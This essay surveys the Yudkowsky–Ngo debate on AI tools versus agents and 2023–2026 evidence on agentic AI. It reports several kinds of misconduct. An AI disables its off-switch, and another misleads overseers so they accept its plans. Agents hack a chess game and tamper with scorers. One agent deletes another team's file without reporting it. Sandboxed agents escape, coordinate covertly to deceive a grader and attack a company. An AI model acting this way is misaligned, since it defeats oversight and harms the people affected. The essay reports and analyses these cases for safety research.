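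A calculation with invented numbers shows why the distant future matters. Suppose an AI makes one paperclip a day and values a paperclip made *n* days from now at γⁿ, where γ is between 0 and 1. It can make a last paperclip today and let people switch it off tonight, which is worth 1. Or it can spend today disabling the switch and make a paperclip every day from tomorrow, which is worth

γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ).

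Disabling the switch is better only if γ is above ½. At γ = 0.4, disabling it is worth 0.67, and at γ = 0.99 it is worth 99. The reader added that many useful jobs need long-term planning, and doubted that a penalty for gaining power would solve the problem. An AI might get around the penalty by building other agents that the penalty does not cover.

### Whether an AI wants its reward

One commenter defended the reward counter story, saying that the trainers had asked the chess AI for a high number rather than wins.

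Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, rejected this picture of reinforcement learning in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He argued that the training algorithm uses reward to strengthen whatever computations led to it, and that reward is not an instruction to the AI. If people press a reward button each time a robot puts trash in a can, they strengthen its tendency to notice trash and carry it there. This would strengthen a desire for button presses only if thoughts about the button were already guiding the robot when they pressed it.

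If Turner is right, a chess AI may not seize the counter even once it is strong enough, because it may never have come to care about it. His argument does not rule out Alexander's other example, an AI that learns to like boards with more white pieces, since training could strengthen that preference too. Some systems could also still come to seek reward. In Daniel Filan's *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, a March 2022 interview for the podcast AXRP, Ngo described a range from systems guided completely by reward to systems that make no reference to it. He expected a mixture and thought neither extreme likely, because reward functions are so useful.

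### The box

One reader described the scenario that had turned them against AI boxing. The AI persuades its keepers that other people have probably built a superintelligence too, that it is safe while the other superintelligences probably are not, and that they must therefore release it to prevent a catastrophe. Several readers thought people would expect this tactic, and that the AI would need an argument simple enough for its keepers to follow and clever enough to overcome their suspicion. One proposed a second team of guards who never speak to the AI and have orders to shoot anyone who seems about to release it. Another reader asked how the first developer could be sure that every other developer would use guards too.

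A better objection is that people let such an AI out by acting on its advice, even if it tricks no one, because it then influences the world through them. They build it to cure cancer, make money or gain a military advantage, and they get none of this until they do what it suggests. Another reader added that rivals may have a similar AI, and that patients die while its owners hesitate. Like Alexander's argument from checking, this objection does not assume that the AI has goals of its own.

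Two other readers thought people had more control than this. One said that AIs are not really black boxes, since people can open them and look. The other compared boxing an AI to not building it arms and legs, arguing that a program does not gain access to its own code just by running on a computer. Ngo also told Filan that researchers can read and change every neuron in a network, but he was pessimistic about understanding the most advanced models in time, partly because their design changes every couple of years. The second reader was right about software, but a planner does not need arms if people carry out its plans.

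### Plans that work if people follow them

Readers on the forum LessWrong had been discussing the transcript since November 2021, two months before Alexander's post. They were responding to the debate itself, but some of them examined the hypothetical planner more closely than Alexander did.

One reader, annoyed that Yudkowsky kept returning to pivotal acts, offered a definition of agency. The most important part was that an agent tries to make it likely that somebody will carry out its plan, as well as likely that the plan will then succeed. It might lie to the analyst who reads its output, for example. In symbols,

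P(goal) = P(people follow the plan) × P(goal, if people follow the plan).

Ngo's planner tries to raise only the last factor, while an agent tries to raise the whole product. Suppose an honest plan would work 90% of the time if accepted, but people would accept it only half the time, for a product of 0.45. A second plan, presented with a misleading summary, would work 80% of the time if accepted, and people would accept it 95% of the time, for a product of 0.76. The planner would choose the honest plan, and the agent would choose the misleading one.

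Another reader asked why it would not be safe to request plans that would succeed if people carried them out. Someone replied that "succeed" is hard to define, because a pivotal act is large, irreversible and affects many things people care about, so any test of success that developers write down will miss some of what they want. The questioner then asked why an AI that learns competence from rewarded answers would not learn good values the same way. The answer was that almost any complicated long-term reward favors competence, but very few favor what people want. This swayed the questioner, who noted that people who gain a lot of power often abandon society's values too.

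A third comment distinguished two kinds of accident. The planner might hand over a booby trap that looks like a nanomachine design, or it might break out of its box while people think it is still working on the design. The formula rules out neither accident, because it describes what the developers want the planner to do without showing that training will produce such a planner.

### Shah's summary

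Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, summarized the debate in issue 171 of the Alignment Newsletter. The audio edition, *Disagreements between alignment "optimists" and "pessimists"* (2022), came out on the Alignment Newsletter Podcast on 23 January, five days after Alexander's post. Shah had sent a draft to Yudkowsky and Ngo in November. He and Yudkowsky discussed it by email, with replies from Ngo, and their emails show how hard it was to state either position in a form its holder would accept.

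Shah described Ngo as saying that narrow AI could save the world but could not destroy it. Ngo did not endorse this, because he thought plenty of people would be willing to use narrow AI in ways that could destroy the world. He also objected to the word "narrow", because he had meant every system short of world-destroying intelligence and agency, including oracles with general abilities.

Yudkowsky was harsher about the planner than he had been in September. He wrote that if its plans are powerful enough to save the world when people carry them out, leaving the execution to people is no significant improvement. If the plans are weaker than that, he wrote, the system is as useless as a rock. He also called it confused to say that no "agent" had wanted the goal. He said he would try to talk without the word if someone got stuck on it, though Alexander centered his post on it two months later.

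In the Alignment Newsletter, Shah expressed "violent agreement" that consequentialist reasoning is a major danger and that high-impact plans require it. His draft gave three reasons why he was still more optimistic than Yudkowsky. He thought that the reasoning might be aimed at a good enough goal without much effort, that people would coordinate to avoid some of the riskiest projects, and that some safeguards that eventually fail still raise the level of intelligence at which failure is fatal. For example, a planner that leaves execution to people can cause extinction only if its plans are too complicated for those people to foresee the results. Shah saw a real chance that this protection would last until somebody could perform a pivotal act.

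This tentatively answers Alexander's open question of whether a boxed AI can be smart enough to be useful and still too weak to escape. The answer depends partly on the pace of change. Shah expected the shallow rules in AI systems to deepen gradually, and thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper break. He wished the debate had spent more time on whether narrow AI could do alignment research, which he considered a major crux.

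### What a text predictor would write

Alexander assumes that GPT-∞ can solve alignment. A reader of the transcript suggested a more modest version, in which someone gives a future GPT-6 the opening of a safety textbook by Yudkowsky dated March 2067. Others replied that the model would predict a likely continuation, which might not be helpful. It might produce a joke book, or a plausible textbook with subtle errors that Yudkowsky might make. It might also predict that an AI had taken over by 2067 and written a fake. The first reader proposed labeling the training texts by source and date, generating many versions of the book, and having safety researchers check them. But the same model would also answer dangerous prompts, and one critic thought other countries would have their own version within about five years.

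Evan Hubinger and colleagues examined the problem of the fake author in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. They argued that the more advanced the alignment paper someone asks a predictor for, the more likely it is that a superintelligent AI, rather than people, would have written it. An accurate predictor then writes what that AI would have written, whatever the AI's aims. One remedy is for the prompt to describe a world in which such AIs are unlikely to exist. On this analysis, Alexander's prompt for a solution to alignment and his prompt for a malevolent agent's actions could make the predictor imitate the same agent.

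In *Simulators* (2022), the pseudonymous writer Janus distinguished imitating an agent from being one, describing a model like GPT-3 as a simulator and the characters in its text as simulacra. The simulator need not share a character's goals, much as the laws of physics do not share the goals of the creatures they govern. Alexander discussed this idea in *Janus' Simulators* (2023). He noted that early AI safety writers had imagined agents, genies and oracles, and that GPT fits none of these categories. In his account, ChatGPT is a simulator playing the character of a helpful assistant.

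This distinction weakens the inference from "GPT-∞ contains a model of a malevolent agent" to "GPT-∞ is nearly a malevolent agent". It also reveals a gap in Alexander's story. When someone enters the malevolent prompt, the imagined agent's actions already appear as text, so gradient descent does not have to connect anything. The danger then depends on what people or programs do with the text.

Veedrac, another pseudonymous writer, told a story about this in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022). The system is "just a GPT", and its owner believes the deliberate gaps in its abilities make it harmless. When the owner asks how to get a lot of paperclips, the model writes a short program that queries the same model for further steps and executes the answers. The owner runs it. The model doesn't want paperclips, but the loop of program and model now pursues them. Veedrac concludes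 that the danger lies in the search for extremely good answers, and that agents are just one form this search takes.

The story supports Yudkowsky's shell command remark as he made it, but not Alexander's version, in which training makes the connection. It also isn't evidence of how often a model would answer a request with such a program, since Veedrac chose the answer. A critic of *Optimality is the tiger* said its claim that agency is independent of optimization power was clearly false on any reasonable definition. The critic also complained that people were very confident in metaphors about consequentialism and never looked beneath them.

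### Ngo's own account

Ngo told Filan that he and Yudkowsky agreed much more than the debate suggested. Even an obedient AI has to work out intermediate steps toward the goals people give it. Its makers want it to reason this way about everything except people, whom it must not treat as means. Ngo accepted that this exception becomes less and less natural as the AI gets better at such reasoning. He was unsure how far the argument applies to systems only somewhat better than people, and he hoped those systems would excel at research before they excelled at seeking power.

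He compared reasoning from unlimited intelligence to designing a train by asking what happens near the speed of light, a comparison that also suits GPT-∞. He gave dogs as an example of selection that never reaches its theoretical limit. In a stylized sense, breeding rewards a dog that takes over the world, but it does not push dogs toward wanting to. Yudkowsky could answer that dogs are not clever enough to try, so the example is better evidence about weak systems than strong ones.

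Filan raised a concern with Ngo that alignment research requires good reasoning about means and ends, and enough knowledge of people to tell what counts as safety, and that these two abilities together may already be the dangerous combination. Ngo agreed that this was a reason not to tell an AI to solve alignment and wait for the result. He wanted better supervision or a deeper understanding of how such systems develop, but said he could not name a specific proposal that he thought would work at that point. This is much more cautious than the hope Alexander had attributed to him, that tools might keep winning forever.

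The debate made Ngo realize that his optimism about governments lacked detail, and he began work on a research agenda to supply it. He also concluded that Yudkowsky's views on intelligence, agency and self-improvement rest on a few linked abstractions that Yudkowsky could not yet make precise. Ngo had pressed this point in public comments that Bensinger quoted in the discussion between Shah and Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had told him that he was judging an idea like probability theory by the standards of Newtonian gravity, which had led to the discovery of Neptune. Ngo answered that "consequentialism" might be more like George Soros's theory of reflexivity, a concept too loosely defined to make reliable predictions. He wanted successful advance predictions because they would help him tell a precise idea from a suggestive metaphor.

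### Alexander questions Yudkowsky

Alexander and Yudkowsky held a follow-up chat in 2022, and the transcript came out in 2023. Readers of Alexander's post had suggested raising AIs like children so that they would care about people, and someone had replied that some children learn only not to get caught. Alexander opened the chat by asking why an AI punished for stealing would not learn a real aversion to it, as most children do.

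Yudkowsky answered that children have inherited machinery for this. Some animals grow thicker fur in the cold because they have a built-in response to it, and chilling a species that lacks the response will not produce the fur. He estimated that the genome can hold about 7.5 megabytes of this machinery. Three billion base pairs at two bits each come to 750 megabytes, and 7.5 remain assuming 90% of that is junk and a tenth of the rest wires the brain. He argued that evolution produced this machinery under particular conditions, such as long contests between cheats and people who detect cheats, and that gradient descent on a far larger network would not produce the same thing.

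Alexander then asked whether an engineer could copy the brain's size and structure, supply the same experiences and get the same morals. He expected the answer to be yes, perhaps by definition. Yudkowsky said that a child's experience is not in the right format for gradient descent. Alexander realized that he had confused evolution with childhood learning, which happen at different times and use different algorithms, whereas in an AI a single training process does both jobs. He said he would have to reexamine all his thoughts on the subject, which was his clearest change of mind in the chat. The correction also applies to his post, which compares AI training both to evolution and to dopamine in the brain.

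Later he asked whether an AI trained on the game Minecraft would pursue each achievement single-mindedly or develop a collection of drives, such as for food or good tools, as humans have. Yudkowsky expected a specialized system to plan fairly directly for the achievements, because enough training in the same environment would remove most other tendencies. He thought even a general AI might behave as intended if its training matched its later use exactly, the score it was trained on captured everything people wanted, it stayed at human level, and none of its outputs in training could do serious harm. He knew of no task meeting these conditions that would save the world.

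Alexander was puzzled by the claim that GPT-2, GPT-3's smaller predecessor, was much less consequentialist than a person, because he thought it pursued the "goal" of imitating text very consistently. Yudkowsky replied that a blender may be very good at blending apples without having that as a goal. He would suspect a goal if the blender spat out oranges, got itself off the counter, broke into the drawer where the apples were, and did this in different houses. His test is whether a system reaches the same result from many different starting points when that would otherwise be improbable. This also answers a commenter who thought that anyone could redescribe any tool as an agent, because the test depends on what the system does when circumstances change.

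By this standard, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo is more consequentialist than people usually are, because it searches through possible moves. Yudkowsky still called it a weak consequentialist, since it steers only a game of Go and will not try to improve itself. The post had used "consequentialist" to mean "agent-like", but Yudkowsky distinguished how strongly a system steers from how much of the world it steers. Alexander replied "Got it" and did not say whether this changed his view of tools and agents. Yudkowsky hoped Alexander would come back and ask what does happen inside an AGI.

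## What AI systems built since then show, 2023 to 2026

GPT-3, Ngo's best example of a capable tool, only predicted text. Its successors write software, run experiments and operate computers, often for hours without help. Alexander had asked whether tools could keep improving without becoming agents, and for this line of systems the answer was no. People turned these tools into agents on purpose, as Gwern had argued in 2016 they would, because agents are more useful. Alexander argued in his post that training could also produce agents by accident, and the evidence on that is newer and more mixed.

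### From text predictor to agent

The first language-model agents needed no new training. In *ReAct* (2022), Shunyu Yao and colleagues showed a model one or two examples of someone alternating between reasoning and actions, such as looking something up. The model then wrote its own action, an ordinary program carried it out and added the result to the text, and the model continued until it reached an answer. In a text game about household chores, this method's success rate was 34 percentage points higher than that of systems trained by imitation or reinforcement learning. AutoGPT, which a programmer released in March 2023, put GPT-4 in a similar loop with a goal and internet access, but it often repeated steps without making progress.

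Such programs closely resemble Yudkowsky's "one line of outer shell command". People wrote the first ones within a year of Alexander's post, rather than leaving gradient descent to make the connection.

Reinforcement learning made these agents much better. From 2024, starting with OpenAI's o1, developers trained language models on tasks that a computer can check, such as programs that must pass a set of tests. In a common method called GRPO, the model attempts the same problem several times, and each attempt gets an advantage

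*A* = (its reward − the group's average reward) / (the group's standard deviation).

If one attempt in four passes, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. Training makes everything the model wrote in the successful attempt more likely, including its detours and checks. Because the problems vary and training rewards only the outcome, it favors systems that can reach a result from many different starting points. Yudkowsky used that ability as his test for a goal, and developers were deliberately selecting for it. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress on three measures, which mostly cover programming and mathematics, where this kind of training works best.

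Developers now build agents on purpose. The claim that agents could arise by accident still applies in a narrower form: an agent built to finish tasks may pick up aims its makers did not choose.

### Whether training teaches reward-seeking

Alexander expected those aims to be about reward. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents the process that scores it and acts on its beliefs about what that process rewards. By this definition, a model that merely has habits that reward strengthened, as in Turner's account, is not reward-seeking.

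Besides their test of broken promises, they ran a larger one on matters of style where neither choice is correct, such as single or double quotation marks in code. They took four versions of o3 from successive stages of one training run. Using invented documents, they taught one copy of each version that the grader liked one style while another authority liked the opposite, and taught a second copy the reverse. The other authority was the model's users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. If *R* is the share of programs written in a given style, the measure is

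Δ = logit *R*(grader likes it, other authority does not) − logit *R*(other authority likes it, grader does not),

where logit *R* = ln(*R*/(1 − *R*)). A positive Δ means that the model sides with the grader. The same formula, applied to the broken promises, gives 0.75 for the early version of o3 (40% against 24%) and 4.2 for the late one (87% against 9%).

On average across 14 coding tests, Δ rose during the run whenever the grader was one of the two authorities. It changed little when the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership or the law, so the later versions had not simply become more suggestible. The researchers also tested two models that had learned to edit the test files when Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, rewarded them for any solution that passed. In one, the average shift toward the grader's style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original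 model. In the other, it was 15, compared with 2.

OpenAI was training o3 to be capable, and an interest in the grader seems to have developed as a side effect. This is the sort of accident Alexander had in mind, though it happened to a system that people were already training to act. The evidence comes from a single run without safety training, and mostly from short programming tasks. On two of the four main tests, the rise was smaller and the evidence mixed. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the pseudonymous writer vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo may not be a reward-seeker, or the invented documents may not have worked on it. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result on a new model would be hard to interpret for this reason.

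Their definition also covers both a model that wants approval for its own sake and one that seeks approval to protect some other aim. The tests cannot distinguish between them, and only the second kind would have goals outside the task.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a mathematical theory of the training pressures that make such traits more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. For example, if all 10,000 attempts in a training run take place in one environment, training has up to 10,000 chances to reinforce a trick that works only there. If the attempts are spread evenly over 100 environments, each local trick gets at most 100 chances, while the habit of working out what the grader rewards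 still gets up to 10,000.

This resembles Yudkowsky's argument that training finds overlapping patterns before it finds a separate solution for each problem. But working out what the user wants is an equally general habit, and it also has 10,000 chances to be rewarded. Reward favors one habit over the other only when the grader rewards something the user did not want, so which habit training strengthens more depends largely on how often graders make mistakes.

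The behavior that training produces also depends on the model it starts from. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that behaviors present before reinforcement learning help predict those present afterwards, although their frequency can change dramatically. Its forecasts use the share π of attempts that show a behavior and that behavior's average advantage *Ā*. In each training batch, the behavior gains weight in proportion to π × *Ā*. To use invented numbers, this product is 0.015 for a behavior in 1% of attempts with an advantage of 1.5, and 0.03 for one in 30% of attempts with an advantage of 0.1, so the more common behavior grows faster at first. If this holds for reward-seeking, developers could predict it, which was not possible in the story of GPT-∞.

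### Cheating

Alexander's post imagined a chess AI that seizes the counter recording its wins. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behavior in AI, tested something close to this. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that the experimenters told models to win against Stockfish, a chess engine they could not beat. OpenAI's o3 never won fairly, but it hacked the game's environment in 88% of its runs, for example by editing the file that stored the board. The earlier o1-preview attempted hacks in 36% of 123 runs. Unlike Alexander's AI, o3 was pursuing the goal people had given it, and it did not wait until it was strong enough to get away with cheating.

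Gray Swan, an AI safety testing company, compares how often agents from different developers cheat on ordinary tasks in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers 20 models. Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer and crossing boundaries. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios, ranges from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared file store, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and did not report the deletion.

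The highest cheating rate is nearly eighty times the lowest, so being a capable agent does not determine how often a system cheats. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, though the uncertainty is wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5). Developers can apparently reduce cheating without giving up agents. A low rate may mean that an agent has no inclination to cheat, or that it has guessed what this particular grader rewards, and the tracker cannot distinguish the two. A high rate does not show that an agent has aims beyond the task, since it may cheat only to finish it. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) adds that its own counts are lower bounds, because the program that reads the transcripts may miss some cases.

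Agents also pick up cheating from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. In another experiment, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, though such agents rarely cheated alone. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. The effect carried over to a new problem, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. A text predictor would be expected to copy what came before, so the spread is weak evidence that the agents have a goal. It does suggest that an agent that behaves well alone may cheat after seeing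 other agents do so.

Faisal reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents working on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, escaped their offline sandbox and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The agents were meant to work separately, but some 1,200 of them posted over 70,000 messages to an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's scorer. This is much closer to Yudkowsky's fear than cheating at chess is. Wanting a good score, or behaving as if they wanted one, was enough to make the agents break out and damage other people's property, without any hidden ambition.

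### Ngo's forgetful experimenter

Ngo's example of a slightly agentic AI was one that loses track of its work after a week or a month. The nearest measurement of such limits is the time horizon, which METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, then fits a logistic curve that predicts an AI's chance of success from that time. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

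The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. If that rate continued, the horizon would pass a 40-hour working week in two months and a working month in nine or ten.

A 27-hour horizon refers to tasks that take humans 27 hours. An AI may need far less time, so the figure does not mean that a model stays coherent for 27 hours, and it does not strictly refute Ngo's example. But Ngo's system was safe only because nobody had trained it for long tasks, and developers have since trained systems for them because such tasks are valuable. Yudkowsky had said that he did not trust such limits to last, and events have supported him on this point.

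Some of METR's results also support Ngo. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An AI that can do days of programming but can't design a useful test for its successors has more uneven abilities than Yudkowsky's comparison of red and blue cars would suggest. The gap may not last, since Kinniment and colleagues found models improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

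### The proofs of 2026

Yudkowsky had conceded that people could plausibly build a superhuman theorem-prover that was not an agent. In 2024, Google DeepMind built AlphaProof, a system of this kind, though not yet superhuman. It combines a language model with AlphaZero's learning method to write formal proofs, which a computer checks. AlphaProof works only with formal statements, and it solved three of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad.

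The major results of 2026 came about differently. On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, 2026). The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, part of the plan came from people.

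OpenAI's use of agents does not show that the problem required them. Testing that would require giving a prover like AlphaProof the same computing power and seeing whether it failed. General agents were available and worked, which is reason enough for a company to use them. The drawback is that a proof checker, which makes the finished proof trustworthy whoever wrote it, does not constrain what the agents do while they look for one. The agents on ExploitGym also had a narrow task. And none of these proofs has prevented anyone from building a dangerous AI, which is what Yudkowsky would have needed a theorem to do.

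### The case for building tools again

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks developers should return to systems without agency. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI". One part would generate theories that explain the data, and another would weigh those theories to answer questions with probabilities. It could speed up science, act as a guardrail on AI agents, and help people build smarter AI more safely. The last use is close to what Ngo proposed in 2021.

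The design tries to keep agency from emerging during training. Either its training objective would not depend on interactions with the real world, or people would ask it only about counterfactual situations. Both measures should remove the reward a predictor can earn by making its own predictions come true. As a guardrail, the system would estimate the chance that an agent's next action causes serious harm and block the action if that chance exceeds a limit. With a limit of 1 in 10,000, for example, it would block an action it rated at 1 in 1,000. The guardrail works only if the system can estimate the risk of actions that nobody has tried before, including those of an agent smarter than itself.

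Yudkowsky's objections to Ngo's hypothetical planner apply here almost unchanged. If a system can identify the action that would best achieve a goal, anyone can make it an agent by putting it in a loop like the one in *ReAct*. Bengio's side can answer that the design is meant to prevent accidents, while laws and security might prevent deliberate misuse of this kind. Separating the two problems seems fair, but it doesn't answer Gwern's objection about competition. Companies have preferred agents because agents do more of the work. The guardrail is the most promising of the three uses in this respect, since a company can add one to an agent it wants to sell anyway.

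### The three men since

Yudkowsky no longer looks to the first powerful AI for a pivotal act. In March 2023 he called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs. He and Soares argue for an international ban in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). He had once wanted a single AI project to stop all the others, and he now wants governments to stop them. This is close to the gentler acts that Ngo had suggested and Yudkowsky had dismissed, except that people would have to do it without a superhuman AI's help.

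The book also restates his case about agency with a newer example. In a 2024 hacking test, o1 found that the server it was supposed to attack had not started. It then found a misconfigured system nearby, used that system to start the server, and had the server print the secret o1 was looking for. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training for success produces this kind of persistence, and that persistence is most of what people mean by wanting. The example supports them on persistence, but it doesn't show whether an AI would carry a goal of its own from one task to the next.

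Alexander reviewed the book on Astral Codex Ten in September 2025. He took its basic argument seriously but was less persuaded by its takeover story, which depends on a new technique suddenly making an AI far more capable. Earlier that year he had helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others in which progress is fast but more continuous. Its companies build agents on purpose, and the accident is that training gives those agents goals nobody intended. In Alexander's 2022 post, the accident was that a tool became an agent at all.

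Ngo moved partway toward the same worry. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), which he wrote with Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann, argues that AI trained with methods like today's could learn to deceive people for reward and to pursue unintended goals outside the situations it was trained in. Højmark and colleagues cite that paper when they call reward-seeking a "natural attractor", almost the phrase Alexander had used for agents. Ngo left OpenAI in late 2024 and now works independently on the theory of agency. His *Towards a Scale-Free Theory of Intelligent Agency* (2025) treats an agent as a coalition of smaller agents with their own goals, rather than a single system maximizing one thing. In it he tries to give the precise account of agency that he had found missing in Yudkowsky's "consequentialism".
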